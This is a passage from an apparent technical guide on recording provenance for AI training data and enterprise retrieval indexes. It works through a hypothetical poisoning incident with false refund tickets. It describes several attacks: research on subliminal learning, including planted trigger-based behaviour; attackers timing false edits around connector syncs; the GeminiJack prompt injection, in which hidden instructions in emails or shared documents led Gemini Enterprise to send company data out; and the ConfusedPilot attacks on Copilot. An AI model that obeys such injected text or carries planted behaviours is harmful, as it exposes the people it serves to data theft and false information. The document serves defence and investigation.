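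Finding near-identical texts requires a different method, usually MinHash. The program breaks each document into short overlapping word sequences and computes a set of numbers from them. The chance that two documents match on any given number equals their similarity *s*, the share of their distinct sequences that appear in both. The program then groups the numbers into *r* buckets of *b* numbers each and treats two documents as duplicates if all the numbers in any bucket match. The probability that it treats them as duplicates is 1 − (1 − *s*^*b*)^*r*.

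The Japanese project used 40 buckets of 20 numbers. The program should catch 99.4% of pairs with a similarity of 0.9 by the formula, but only 37% of pairs at 0.8. (The paper gives 92.5% for a similarity of 0.9, which is the result for 20 buckets.) A wiki page that shares a fifth of its word sequences with a ticket has practically no chance of matching it. A search for shared passages would do better. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes a method that finds any 50-token passage two documents share, which would connect the ticket to the wiki page if the pasted text were at least that long.

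Near-duplicates also differ in content, and sometimes the difference is important. An attacker could copy a genuine refund policy, change one line and publish it. If the deduplication program matches the two pages and keeps whichever the crawler visited last, the false version may replace the true one. The record therefore needs a separate hash for each discarded version, and preferably its text.

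### Merging and labelling

Two source systems may use the same number for different things. If ticket 48213 and wiki page 48213 go into one dataset, their identifiers have to include the name of the system, or one record may overwrite the other.

People who merge whole datasets can bring in material they didn't know was there. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with 83 popular post-training datasets. They used language models to identify each dataset's sources from its documentation, papers and blog posts, then repeated the search for those sources, which produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the problems in Omni-MATH, a mathematics test for AI models. Caco-1.3M's creators had never added the test themselves, but the problems came from two other datasets that had included it directly.

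The open-instruct-v1 collection had a redundancy rate of 46.48%, counting only exact matches, because the same data had entered it by more than one route. Poisoned examples could spread in the same way, so removing their source once might not be enough. Links between datasets remain useful even after someone has rewritten the examples and text comparison no longer works. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find sources that a dataset's creators failed to mention or deliberately hid, and that people have to check the language models' less certain findings.

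Labelling gives an item a second author. In the example company's fine-tuning data, a customer may have written the question and an employee the approved answer. If the record has a single author field, investigators can't tell whether the false refund rule came from a ticket or someone typed it into the answer. The record needs a separate author and time for each part. For outside annotators, a code for each person is enough to find everything that person labelled.

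### Chunks and embeddings

A chunk's number within a document is a poor identifier. If engineers halve the chunk length in April, chunk 2 of a page begins somewhere else, and a March log that refers to "chunk 2" leads to the wrong passage. An identifier made from the source revision, the chunk's start and end positions, and the version of the chunking settings stays correct. The positions also help investigators find every chunk containing the false sentence when neighbouring chunks overlap, as they do in many systems to keep sentences at the boundaries whole. The sentence may then be in two chunks, and investigators have to remove both.

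An embedding does not include the passage it represents or the name of its source, so each embedding needs a pointer to its chunk. Without the pointer, a search could find the closest match to a question, but the system would have no text to give the language model. Each embedding also needs the chunk's hash, so that the system can detect whether someone has changed the text without recomputing the embedding. Otherwise, a search could return the new text because the old text matched the question.

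Embeddings from different models can't be compared with each other, so the company has to recompute all 4,000,000 after upgrading its embedding model. If it hasn't recorded which version it used before, nobody can rerun a search from March to find out why it returned the false chunk.

### Sampling and snapshots

Sampling determines which items enter a training set and how often. *xGen-small Technical Report* notes that some pipelines keep one copy of a duplicated document and then repeat that copy in the training data. An attacker who published the same page many times could benefit from this, so the record should include how many times each item appears.

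Once the set is complete, the company should take a snapshot, a fixed and identifiable copy of a dataset or index at one moment. A snapshot can begin with a manifest, which lists every item's identifier and hash. A single hash of the whole list serves as the snapshot's name. At 100 bytes per entry, a manifest for 50,000 examples takes 5 MB. Investigators can't recover the text of the deleted tickets from hashes, so the company should save the examples too. At 2,000 characters each, the examples take another 100 MB.

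Software developers keep successive versions of their code in Git, which was designed for small text files and handles large datasets poorly. Data version control tools offer similar functions for datasets, letting engineers name a version, compare it with another and return to it later, while the large files stay in separate storage. With both fine-tuning sets under version control, the company can search each one for the false instruction and list the examples that changed between April and May. Without version control, the May job may have overwritten the April file.

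The search index changes every day. Saving its 16 GB of embeddings nightly would take 5.8 TB a year, so it is more practical to save a full snapshot once a month and log every addition, change and deletion in between.

### Logging a training run

*Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) recommends automatically recording the dataset version, exact code version, random seeds, hardware, library versions and container image (the packaged software environment) for each run. Investigators of a poisoning attack also need to know which base model was used and the order of the training examples.

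Training programs process examples in batches and save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate stages. Suppose the example company trains on one batch of 50 at each step, so a full pass through its 50,000 examples takes 1,000 steps. During the first pass, the checkpoint saved after step *t* has trained on the first 50 × *t* examples in the shuffled order. A false example at position 31,000 is therefore used at step 620. The checkpoint from step 600 can't have been affected by it, but the one from step 700 may have been. Checkpoints saved after the first pass have all trained on every example, so the order can't rule any of them out.

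In principle, engineers can reconstruct the order from the random seed, but only with the same shuffling code, library versions and number of parallel processes. Saving the list of identifiers itself is safer. At 8 bytes per identifier, the list takes up 400 KB for the company's 50,000 examples and about 1.2 GB for a corpus of 155 million documents. Pre-training programs often join several short documents into one long sequence, in which case the log has to list the documents in each sequence.

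Logged settings can be wrong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used models from PolyPythia, a published family in which certain models should have started from different random weights. They found that the released models had not used different seeds for those weights, so they had to train two replacements. A hash of each run's starting weights would have exposed the error immediately.

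### Text written by other models

When a language model has written a training example, the author field should identify that model, its exact version and the base model it came from. The record should also include the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, and any filter applied to the output. Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that an inspector can't always recover this information from the text.

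In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, without the owl instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose owls. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

Other teams have reproduced the effect, but its strength varies widely with the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. They trained one student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. With the smallest possible add-on, it named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained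 by updating all its weights.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded from similar results that only LoRA produces the effect. Feng and colleagues dispute this because full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more data. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (the model's standing instructions) as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure fell to 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

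Cloud and colleagues reported that the preference passed between models with the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model from a different developer. Their mathematical explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's output moves it towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

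Tang and colleagues have since shown that transfer can occur without a shared base. They detected it in small Pythia models even when teacher and student differed in both initial weights and the order of their pre-training data, but it was much weaker. Among students that favoured the target animal more than every control did, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when the base models were identical and 0.8 points when they differed. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. A shared base model therefore remains the main warning sign, and a company can check for it only if it has recorded the base of both models.

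More serious behaviour than a preference for owls can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), who include three of the original researchers, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names, although its training data contained no names or French. This student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which an ordinary text dataset doesn't include. The team also reports transfer from text alone, using 4.5 million sequences and a teacher altered by a different method.

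Reading the data can sometimes help. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference answered ordinary questions, and the researchers filtered out answers that referred to the preference. Feng and colleagues note that people and language models could often still find traces of it in the remaining answers. A reader has far fewer clues when the data is only numbers. Recording which model generated each example doesn't expose that model's bias, but once a company learns that the model is compromised, it can use the record to find every example the model wrote.

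The same applies to models that only select data. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that transfers a preference by picking examples from an existing dataset, so the filtering record should include the selecting model and its prompt.

The example company could create this problem for itself if it uses the assistant fine-tuned on 1 April to draft some of the approved answers for 1 May. The drafts may repeat the false refund rule. They derive from the 30 tickets through the April model, so a forward trace from the tickets will miss them unless the record shows that the April model wrote them.

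### Capturing the record, and what it costs

Engineers can record lineage by adding logging calls to their programs, collecting logs from the system that schedules the programs, or writing entries by hand.

Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, took the first approach and followed individual training examples. Their software, FG-Trac, adds small logging functions to the training program and keeps five logs:

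- a pseudonym for each person or subject in the data
- whether each example went into training, validation or testing
- for models that combine several kinds of input, how much weight each kind received
- scores that estimate how each example affected particular predictions
- times, model versions, computing costs and other training events

FG-Trac also makes changes to the logs detectable. In a test using an image classifier and 60,000 small pictures, an average pass through the data took 9.47 seconds with logging and 9.31 without, a difference smaller than the normal variation between passes. Accuracy was almost the same, at 76.2% with logging and 76.4% without. After 100 passes, the logs took up 1.2 GB, over six times the size of the uncompressed pictures.

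Training slowed much more for a model that combines brain scans with patient details. Each pass took 2.48 times as long on one dataset and 2.93 times as long on another, though predictions were no slower. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to logging every batch and storing data for the effect scores. They didn't measure the two separately, but according to their analysis the scores take the most computation, so a company that only needs to know which examples a checkpoint trained on could leave them out. They didn't test a language model. FG-Trac also doesn't protect against an operator who turns off the logging.

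For larger runs, *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes a library called yProv4ML. A developer marks the start and end of a run in the code and adds calls that log settings, measurements and files, such as source code and checkpoints. The library writes this record in a PROV format. *yProv4ML* (2025), by the same researchers, explains that when many processors work in parallel, each process writes its own file and another file can link them. The researchers used the library on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory while training models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on satellite images.

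Padovani and colleagues call the overhead minimal but report file sizes, not running times. Moving long series of measurements into a format designed for numerical data reduced one provenance file from 39.82 MB to 2.35 MB. The library logs the dataset as a whole, and the researchers leave the contribution of individual examples to future work. The example company would therefore also need a snapshot that lists every item.

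Logging whole jobs adds little overhead. *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (2020) and *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (2026) both report less than 1%. According to *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (2019), placing log entries in a queue helps keep overhead low because the main program doesn't have to wait while another program stores them. Tracking data through the calculation of a model's weights adds far more overhead. In a test reported in *ProvQML* (2026), it increased the running time from 54 to 272.8 seconds.

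Entries made by hand are the least reliable. *Twelve quick tips* warns that spreadsheets and improvised text logs make it hard to tell which configuration produced a result. But a few facts can only be recorded by hand, such as where the employee found the text she pasted into the wiki on 12 March.

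## Recording data that arrives through connectors

A training job reads a dataset that stays the same while the job runs, but a connector copies from systems that people are still using. The example company's ticket connector runs at 02:00 every night. It ran 78 times between the first false ticket and the report of 20 May, and any of those runs could have changed what the assistant could find. Investigators need a record of the runs as well as the items to work out what the assistant had access to on a given day.

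### How a connector copies content

Microsoft and Google both sell AI assistants that search a company's other software, and both publish instructions for the connectors that supply the assistants' data. The two companies' connectors go through much the same steps.

An administrator first gives the connector a login in the source system, usually a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Microsoft's connector for Confluence, a widely used wiki, can copy only the pages that its service account can read. Copying permissions can require far greater rights than reading. Microsoft's connector for the ticket system Jira needs an account that can administer Jira if users are to find only the tickets they are allowed to see. Google Cloud's *Connect Microsoft SharePoint Online with data ingestion* explains that the connector needs full control of the SharePoint sites it copies,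 because ordinary read permission doesn't reveal user groups and roles. The company should record which account each connector used and what that account could read, since the connector can't have added anything else to the index.

The connector then makes a first full copy and may split one ticket into several items. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores*, Gemini Enterprise keeps Jira's issues, comments, attachments and worklogs in separate stores. Each item needs a link to its ticket. Otherwise, an investigator who finds false text in an attachment can't tell which customer's ticket it came with.

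From then on the connector runs two kinds of sync. An incremental sync fetches what people have added or changed since the last one, and a full sync goes through the whole source again. By default, Microsoft's Confluence and Jira connectors run an incremental sync every 15 minutes and a full sync every day. Google's incremental syncs run every three hours by default, and administrators can schedule full syncs of content at intervals from three hours to seven days. Some source systems can also send a webhook, an automatic message to a web address, whenever something changes. Microsoft's Jira connector requests permission to create webhooks.

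The fetch time in an item's record has to come from a log of the actual sync, because syncs don't always follow their schedule. Microsoft warns that a sync may start up to an hour late. If a sync is still running when the next one of the same kind is due, the next one doesn't run. In Google's product, an administrator who pauses a sync cancels the run in progress, and resuming doesn't continue it.

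Next, the connector converts the content into a form the index accepts. In Google Cloud's guide for companies that build their own connectors, the connector turns each item into a standard document with content, metadata, permissions and a unique identifier. Google recommends that the connector first write these documents to cloud storage, and that the index import them from there. A company that keeps the stored files instead of overwriting them has an exact copy of what each sync brought in.

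Every item also comes with an access control list, which names the people and groups who may see the item. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* describes this list as the part that enforces permissions. The source system and the assistant may have different names for the same person, so the connector has to match that person's accounts, usually by email address. The connector also has to remove items that people have deleted from the source, but many syncs don't.

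### Connectors that query the source live

Some connectors fetch data only when a user asks a question, instead of copying it in advance. The assistant sends a query to the source system and uses the text it receives in the answer. Google and Microsoft call this federation. Microsoft's version uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard through which AI applications request data from other software. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* lists Notion, HubSpot and Google Calendar among the available sources, and Microsoft has announced that customers will be able to build their own connectors.

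| | Connector that copies | Connector that queries live |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Usually one service account | Each user's own account |
| Time of fetching | At each sync | At each question |
| Effect of deleting an item at the source | The copy stays until a sync removes it | New answers can't use the item |
| Evidence left afterwards | The index and the sync log | Only what the company logged |

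Live queries avoid several of the problems described below, because the source system applies its current permissions and a corrected page affects the next answer. However, they leave the company no corpus to search after an attack. If a live connector returns a false sentence at 10:00 and someone edits it out of the page at 10:05, the company has no copy of the sentence unless it logged the returned text.

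For each live query, the company should log the user, the time, the query, the identifier and revision of every item returned, and the returned text. At 10,000 questions a day, each with five passages of 2,000 characters, the text would take up 100 MB a day, or 36.5 GB a year. Microsoft lets administrators audit live connectors in Purview, its compliance product. The company should test whether its audit entries include the returned text, because an entry showing only that a query took place wouldn't help much.

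The main objection to logging returned text is that it creates a second copy of sensitive data, which companies often choose live queries to keep in one place. A short retention period reduces the exposure, but a 30-day log would not have helped the example company, which received its first report 78 days after the attack began. One compromise is to keep the text for longer when outsiders can write to the source, and to keep only hashes and revision numbers for other sources.

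Administrators also need a dated list of the connectors in use. Microsoft enables its live connectors by default. Only administrators can see a new connector for the first seven days, and then it becomes available to users, so a company can gain a data source without anyone there deciding to add it.

### Edited pages and an index that never stands still

When an employee edits a wiki page, its address and identifier stay the same, and the connector replaces the old text in the index. An investigator who follows the link in an answer generated before the edit sees the new text. She can detect the change if the text's hash differs from the recorded hash, or if the logged answer quotes words that the page no longer contains.

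The remedy is to record the source revision and keep the earlier text. Standard settings may not do this. By default, Microsoft's Confluence connector indexes a page's creator, latest editor and date of last change, but not its version number. An investigator would have to compare that date with the wiki's history to find the right version. The latest editor also may not have written the text in question, and may only have corrected its spelling.

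A connector that syncs once a night copies only the version of a page that is live at that moment. An attacker who knows the schedule can insert a false sentence just before the sync and remove it soon after, much as in the attack on Wikipedia's published copies. The assistant then uses the false version until the next sync, while the live page looks normal. More frequent syncs shorten this period. The company can also record the page's full history at each sync, including versions that lasted only a few minutes.

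The index never shows all the sources as they were at a single moment, either. The ticket sync of 4 March took 40 minutes, and customers could open or change tickets during that time. If the wiki and the shared drive sync on other schedules, the index combines Monday night's tickets with Tuesday morning's files. Signs of a mismatch include a comment whose ticket is missing from the index and an item count that differs from the source's.

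The company can define "the corpus on 10 April" exactly in the index if every logged change has a serial number and each monthly snapshot records the number of the last change it includes. The source systems can't provide an exact version because the company can't stop its employees working while it copies everything.

### Deletions that do not reach the index

An incremental sync fetches only new and changed items from the source, so it misses changes such as a deleted ticket. Microsoft confirms that items removed from the source remain in the index after an incremental sync, and Google's incremental syncs also omit deletions.

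Microsoft's *Copilot connectors SDK best practices*, a guide for developers, explains that a periodic full sync removes any indexed item that it can't find in the source. Developers can also program an incremental sync to report deletions. With the default settings of Microsoft's Confluence connector, a deleted page can remain in the index for about a day. With Google's longest sync interval, it can remain for a week. When a partner or customer has built the connector, Microsoft can't see the source directly and depends on the connector to report deletions.

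The example company had switched off full syncs of its ticket system because going through 900,000 tickets slowed the system down for support staff. At 03:00 on 15 April, the retention rule deleted the 30 false tickets. The next incremental sync fetched only tickets that customers or staff had opened or changed since the previous night, so it returned none of the 30, and their chunks stayed in the index. The index still holds all 120 chunks, four per ticket, because the company removes duplicates from its training data but not from its index. The retention job added a line to each ticket's provenance record, but the connector doesn't read those records.

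On 20 May this failure helps the investigators, since the index has the only searchable copy of the tickets' text. They should take a snapshot of the index before anyone turns full syncs back on, because the next full sync would remove the 120 chunks they need as evidence.

In normal operation, the company can detect deletions without copying every ticket again. Once a day, it can download a list of only the current ticket numbers and compare it with the index. At 20 bytes per number, the list for 900,000 tickets is 18 MB. The company can then immediately hide any indexed tickets missing from the list from the assistant and, where the law allows, keep their text in separate storage for a fixed period.

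A connector can stop finding an item that nobody has deleted. The service account may have lost access to a project, or someone may have changed the connector's settings. Microsoft's Jira connector has an optional filter that indexes only tickets created or changed within a recent period, so older tickets drop out of the index while they are still in Jira. The record should therefore list a missing item as not found by the connector, and include the reason once someone has established it.

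In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) showed the danger of outdated copies by testing Microsoft 365 Copilot with documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. In their scenario, a dishonest employee writes a false sales report, shares it and later deletes it. For a short time after the deletion, Copilot continued to use the false figures and cite the report, but the link led to an error page, so a reader couldn't check who had written it.

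To measure how long false content kept influencing answers after its removal, the researchers asked Copilot the same question repeatedly until the answer changed. The influence lasted about 42 seconds after they deleted the whole document and about 74 seconds after they removed only the false passage. In a related test, genuine information remained available for about 164 seconds after its owner deleted the document and 183 seconds after the owner deleted only the passage. RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute these delays to the design of the search step, which doesn't check whether the original still exists and uses an index that Copilot updates at intervals.

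Those short periods apply to Microsoft's own file system as it worked in 2024, not to outside systems that Copilot reaches through connectors, where the default interval between full syncs is a day. Live connectors avoid this delay for the sources they cover. Microsoft's *Full refresh of custom connectors datasource* (2025) announced a full sync for customers' own connectors that would automatically remove deleted items, and listed it as in development. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) describes a feature, which Microsoft now marks as launched, that updates permissions more often than the daily full sync but doesn't cover deletions.

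### Service accounts and outside writers

A connector logs in with its own account, and a badly configured one records itself as the author of everything it copies. The error is easy to spot because thousands of items list the same program as their author. To fix this, the company should use separate fields for the account that wrote each item and the account that fetched it. Microsoft's Jira connector copies the name and email address of the person who reported a ticket. For wiki pages, the default fields contain people's names, which two employees may share, so the company should add the account identifier if the source provides one.

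Even a correct author field may not show whether the author works for the company. Customers can write to a ticket system, anyone can send an email, and people in other organisations can share files or send calendar invitations. Their text then enters the same index as the company's own policies. A company can look for outside text by listing the email domains of the authors in its index. For each item, it should record whether the writer was an employee, a partner or an outsider, and whether that person can still change the item.

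A vulnerability called GeminiJack showed that outside content can reach an enterprise assistant without a break-in. The security firm Noma found it in Google's Gemini Enterprise and the related Vertex AI Search, and published its report in December 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. When an employee later searched for a related topic, the system retrieved the attacker's text along with the company's and followed the instructions. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the assistant could then search the company's mail, calendars and documents and send what it found to the attacker.

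The employee didn't have to open the attacker's message or click on anything. Noma told SecurityWeek that an attacker could share a document without triggering a notification (*Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*). In that case, nobody at the company would remember receiving it. Its outside owner could also edit it or stop sharing it afterwards, so the company would depend on its own copy and a record of the outside account.

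Google confirmed Noma's findings to SecurityWeek and said it had dealt with the vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with their retrieval and indexing systems. Google also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows as Gemini Enterprise. Noma told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the fix would stop a variant of the attack.

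GeminiJack was a demonstration by researchers. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats it as a hazard because the press article reviewed for the entry reported no actual harm. GeminiJack is a prompt injection attack, in which the attacker's text acts as a command, whereas the example company's false tickets supply false information. Both arrive through a connector, and an investigator of either would need to know which outside account supplied the text and when the connector fetched it.

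### Permissions and histories that change later

The access control list in the index is also a copy and can be out of date. If a manager removes a group's access to a page, members may still receive answers from that page until a sync copies the change. According to the setup instructions for Microsoft's Confluence and Jira connectors, only full syncs update group permissions, although the change launched in 2026 is meant to make these updates more frequent. Google syncs content and group membership separately, so one can be current while the other is days old.

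The index's copy of the permissions can also differ from the original from the start. Microsoft's Confluence connector applies restrictions set on a page or on its space (the section of the wiki it belongs to), but ignores those set on a parent page. A mismatch typically shows up when a user receives an answer from a page she can't open. To find out who could have seen a false answer, investigators need the permissions the index was applying at the time, so the company should record every permission change along with changes to the text.

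Investigating poisoning also requires a list of who could edit each item, which connectors don't usually copy. The access control list in a search index covers only who may read the item. The example company can save each source's editing rights once a week. For most wiki pages, one list per space is enough, and this takes almost no storage.

Administrators limit how long source systems keep old page versions, deleted mail and login records, often to save space or comply with privacy rules. After the limit passes, the link in the provenance record still has the right revision number but no longer leads to anything. The false tickets disappeared 43 days after the first one arrived, and the company heard of the problem 35 days later. A company should compare each source's retention period with how long it would realistically take to notice an attack. If the retention period is shorter, the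 connector has to copy the history along with the content.

### An event log with two times

Most of these breaks happen because the source and the index change at different times, and the company records only the latest state of each. The main remedy is an append-only event log, a list of changes where programs can add entries but can't alter or remove existing ones. Each entry records when the change happened at the source and when the connector detected it.

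| Entry | Event | Item | Happened at source | Connector detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,204,310 | Created | Ticket 48213, version 1 | 3 March, 14:12 | 4 March, 02:11 |
| 1,219,877 | Edited | Wiki page 3120, revision 9 | 12 March, 10:25 | 13 March, 02:31 |
| Not yet written | Not found | Ticket 48213 | 15 April, 03:00 | At the next full comparison |

The other 29 tickets have entries like the one for ticket 48213. Each entry also includes the author, the content hash, the service account and the sync number. The text can stay in separate storage, linked by the hash. The entry numbers, the page number and the times on 12 and 13 March are invented.

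To find out what the index held on 10 April, an investigator follows three steps:

1. Select every entry that the connector wrote on or before 10 April, using the detection time.
2. For each item, keep only the most recent of these entries.
3. Leave out every item whose most recent entry records a removal.

The result includes version 1 of all 30 tickets, and therefore their 120 chunks. It also includes revision 9 of the wiki page, with the text the employee pasted into it on 12 March. So on 10 April the assistant could have found the false refund rule in either the ticket system or the wiki. To save time, the investigator can start from the 1 April snapshot and apply only the entries after it.

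The investigator can also use the same log to find what the ticket system itself contained on a given date, by taking every entry now available and selecting by the time at the source. The two results differ once the log has an entry for the deletion.

| Date | False tickets in the ticket system | Their chunks in the index |
|---|---|---|
| End of 3 March | At least 1 | 0 |
| 10 April | 30 | 120 |
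| 20 April | 0 | 120 |

Recording both the source time and the detection time prevents two different mistakes. Suppose the assistant gave a customer the false refund answer on 20 April. If the log had only source times, the tickets would seem to have left the system five days earlier, and an investigator might wrongly rule them out. If it had only detection times, the tickets would seem to have existed until the company next ran a full comparison, and the investigator would have no reason to look at the retention rule. The row for 3 March also helps rule out a source. Ticket 48213 existed that evening, but the connector had not yet copied it, so an answer given then can't have come from it.

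An attacker may be able to falsify the time the source gives for a change, just like an item's creation time. When the source gives no time, as often happens with deletions, the log should contain a range, from when the connector last found the item to when it first could not. For the 30 tickets, the retention job's records give the exact time.

This method assumes that the index changes as soon as the connector detects a change. That is close enough for a nightly sync, but the delay can matter when updates are frequent. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that a new malicious document took between 38 seconds and about 12 minutes to affect Copilot's answers, depending on the attack and the number of documents. A company whose connector receives changes by webhook should therefore keep a separate log entry for when each chunk becomes searchable.

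The log should also have an entry for the start and end of every sync, with the number of items and any errors. Without these entries, a week when the connector was broken looks the same as a week when nobody edited anything. If an entry is wrong, the company adds a correction that refers to it and leaves the original in place.

The log needs little storage space. If people make 5,000 changes a day across the three systems and each entry takes 500 bytes, it grows by 2.5 MB a day, or about 0.9 GB a year. Old versions of the text take more room, but even at 2,000 characters per change they would add less than 4 GB a year. Exporting the information from a commercial product can be harder than storing it. According to Microsoft's setup guide, the main text of an item can be searched but not retrieved as a property, so a company that uses a hosted index should find out before an incident whether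 it can export the index's contents.

### Text that people copy between sources

The event log has an entry for the employee's edit of 12 March, but the entry isn't linked to the ticket. A program can often recover the link by looking for the same wording in different sources.

Suppose the false instruction is 64 words long and fills one of the ticket's four chunks. The program cuts it into 64 − 4 = 60 overlapping five-word sequences. The wiki page is 304 words long, including the pasted passage, so it has 300 sequences. If no sequence occurs twice, all 60 from the ticket's chunk are among the page's 300.

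The two texts share only a fifth of their sequences (60 / 300 = 0.2), so MinHash would almost certainly miss the match. A better measure for pasted text is containment, which divides the number of shared sequences by the number in the shorter text:

containment = shared sequences / sequences in the shorter text = 60 / 60 = 1

A score of 1 means the whole chunk appears in the wiki page. If all 30 tickets have the same wording, the search returns all 30 and can't show which one the employee copied. That matters little here, because the same account opened them all.

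A match doesn't show which text was copied from the other. The log provides evidence, since the connector fetched the first ticket on 4 March and the employee edited the page eight days later. But both texts could have come from a third document, such as an old policy email. The company should therefore store the link as inferred, with the method and the score, and ask the employee to confirm it.

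The program needs the ticket's text for this comparison. On 20 May it can use the 120 chunks in the index. If a full sync had removed them and the company had kept only a content hash for each ticket, the comparison would be impossible. If the company isn't allowed to keep the text, it can keep a short hash of each five-word sequence instead. At 300 sequences per item and 8 bytes per hash, 1,000,000 items take 2.4 GB. These hashes still need protection, because someone can test guessed phrases against them.

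Running the comparison when text arrives is better than waiting for an attack. On 13 March, the program could have compared the new wiki revision with all earlier text from outsiders and reported that the company's wiki now contained a customer's words. An employee could then have checked the refund rule against the real policy. To avoid constant false alarms, the program has to ignore common wording such as email signatures and legal notices. It should judge how common wording is by how many different accounts use it, because otherwise an attacker could get a passage ignored by sending it thousands of times.

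Small changes to the wording reduce the score only slightly. Changing one word affects at most five of the 60 sequences, so containment stays at about 0.92 or higher. But changing every fifth word, 12 in all, can affect all 60 sequences and reduce the score to zero. The method will usually miss paraphrases and translations, as well as screenshots unless the company extracts the text from images. Very short passages match too many unrelated documents to be useful.

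Comparing embeddings can find some paraphrases because it matches text by meaning. In the example company, it would also return every genuine page about refunds, including the correct policy that the false instruction contradicts. Someone would have to read the results, so this method works better for searching from one known false statement than for checking every new item.

The assistant's own text can enter the sources in the same way. An employee saves a useful answer as a wiki page, or a support agent pastes it into a reply to a customer, and the connector copies it back into the index with a person listed as the author. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how this spreads an attack. A user asks Copilot a question, receives false information and puts it into a new document, which Copilot can then use to answer other people. The new documents, written by honest employees, remain even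 if the attacker deletes the original poisoned document.

The example company can compare new wiki pages and ticket replies with its log of the assistant's answers, using the same five-word sequences. It can also attach an answer number to any text that someone copies or saves using the assistant's "copy" or "save" button. Neither method will detect an answer that an employee rewrites in her own words. For pages that set policy, the company can add a required field to the wiki's editing form for the source of the information.

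## Protecting the records against tampering

The example company's event log is in an ordinary database, so an administrator could edit an entry in seconds, even though the company calls the log append-only. On 20 May, the investigators need to know whether the entry for ticket 48213 has changed since the connector wrote it on 4 March. How they can check depends on who might have changed it.

| Person | Possible change | What would reveal it |
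|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen password | Replaces a stored text and its hash | A signature on the hashes |
| Administrator who can use the signing key | Deletes a log entry and signs the shortened log | An earlier hash of the log, kept outside the company |
| Contractor that trains the model | Leaves out steps or adds its own data | A statement signed by the hardware, or a mathematical proof of the training |
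| Supplier or customer | Provides false text from the start | None of these |

Insiders need little skill to do damage. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, warns in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) that anyone who can write to a data store could alter training data. An insider could also replace a newly saved checkpoint and force the training job to restart from it, or change the settings that determine how much each source counts in training. Changing those settings would strengthen a poisoned source without altering any document, so the company has to protect its settings and checkpoints as well as its data.

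### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, the usual hashing method, produces a 32-byte content hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. But someone who can edit a stored text can often edit its recorded hash too.

A digital signature makes this harder. The company lists all its hashes and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the signing program should be able to use. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list. An intruder who changes a text and its hash can't produce a valid signature for the altered list without the private key. The hashes should cover each item's provenance fields as well as its text, or an intruder could change the recorded author and the signature would still be valid.

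Developers already sign finished models in this way. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, explains that signing lets a recipient confirm that a model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has tampered with it since. According to its documentation, the signing tool *model-signing 1.1.1* first verifies the signature, then recomputes the hashes of the model's files and compares them with the signed ones.

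In 2021, Stokes, England and Kane at Microsoft proposed VAMP, an early system for authenticating datasets, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They adapted it from a system for proving the origin of news photographs and videos. A dataset's creator writes a manifest with a description and hashes of the data, then signs it. A fine-tuned model's manifest links to the manifests of its base model and training data, so a reader can trace the model back to its original sources.

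For large datasets, VAMP can hash each block of data separately, which lets a training program check a batch just before using it. But engineers often try several batch sizes, and the creator would have to compute a separate set of hashes for each. Stokes and colleagues implemented VAMP as a web service but didn't measure its overhead in machine learning.

A signature is only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can use the key. To reduce the risk of key theft, Sigstore, a free signing service, links each signature to an identity through a short-lived certificate. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. Short-lived certificates don't protect against tampering by an administrator who is allowed to sign.

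### Merkle trees

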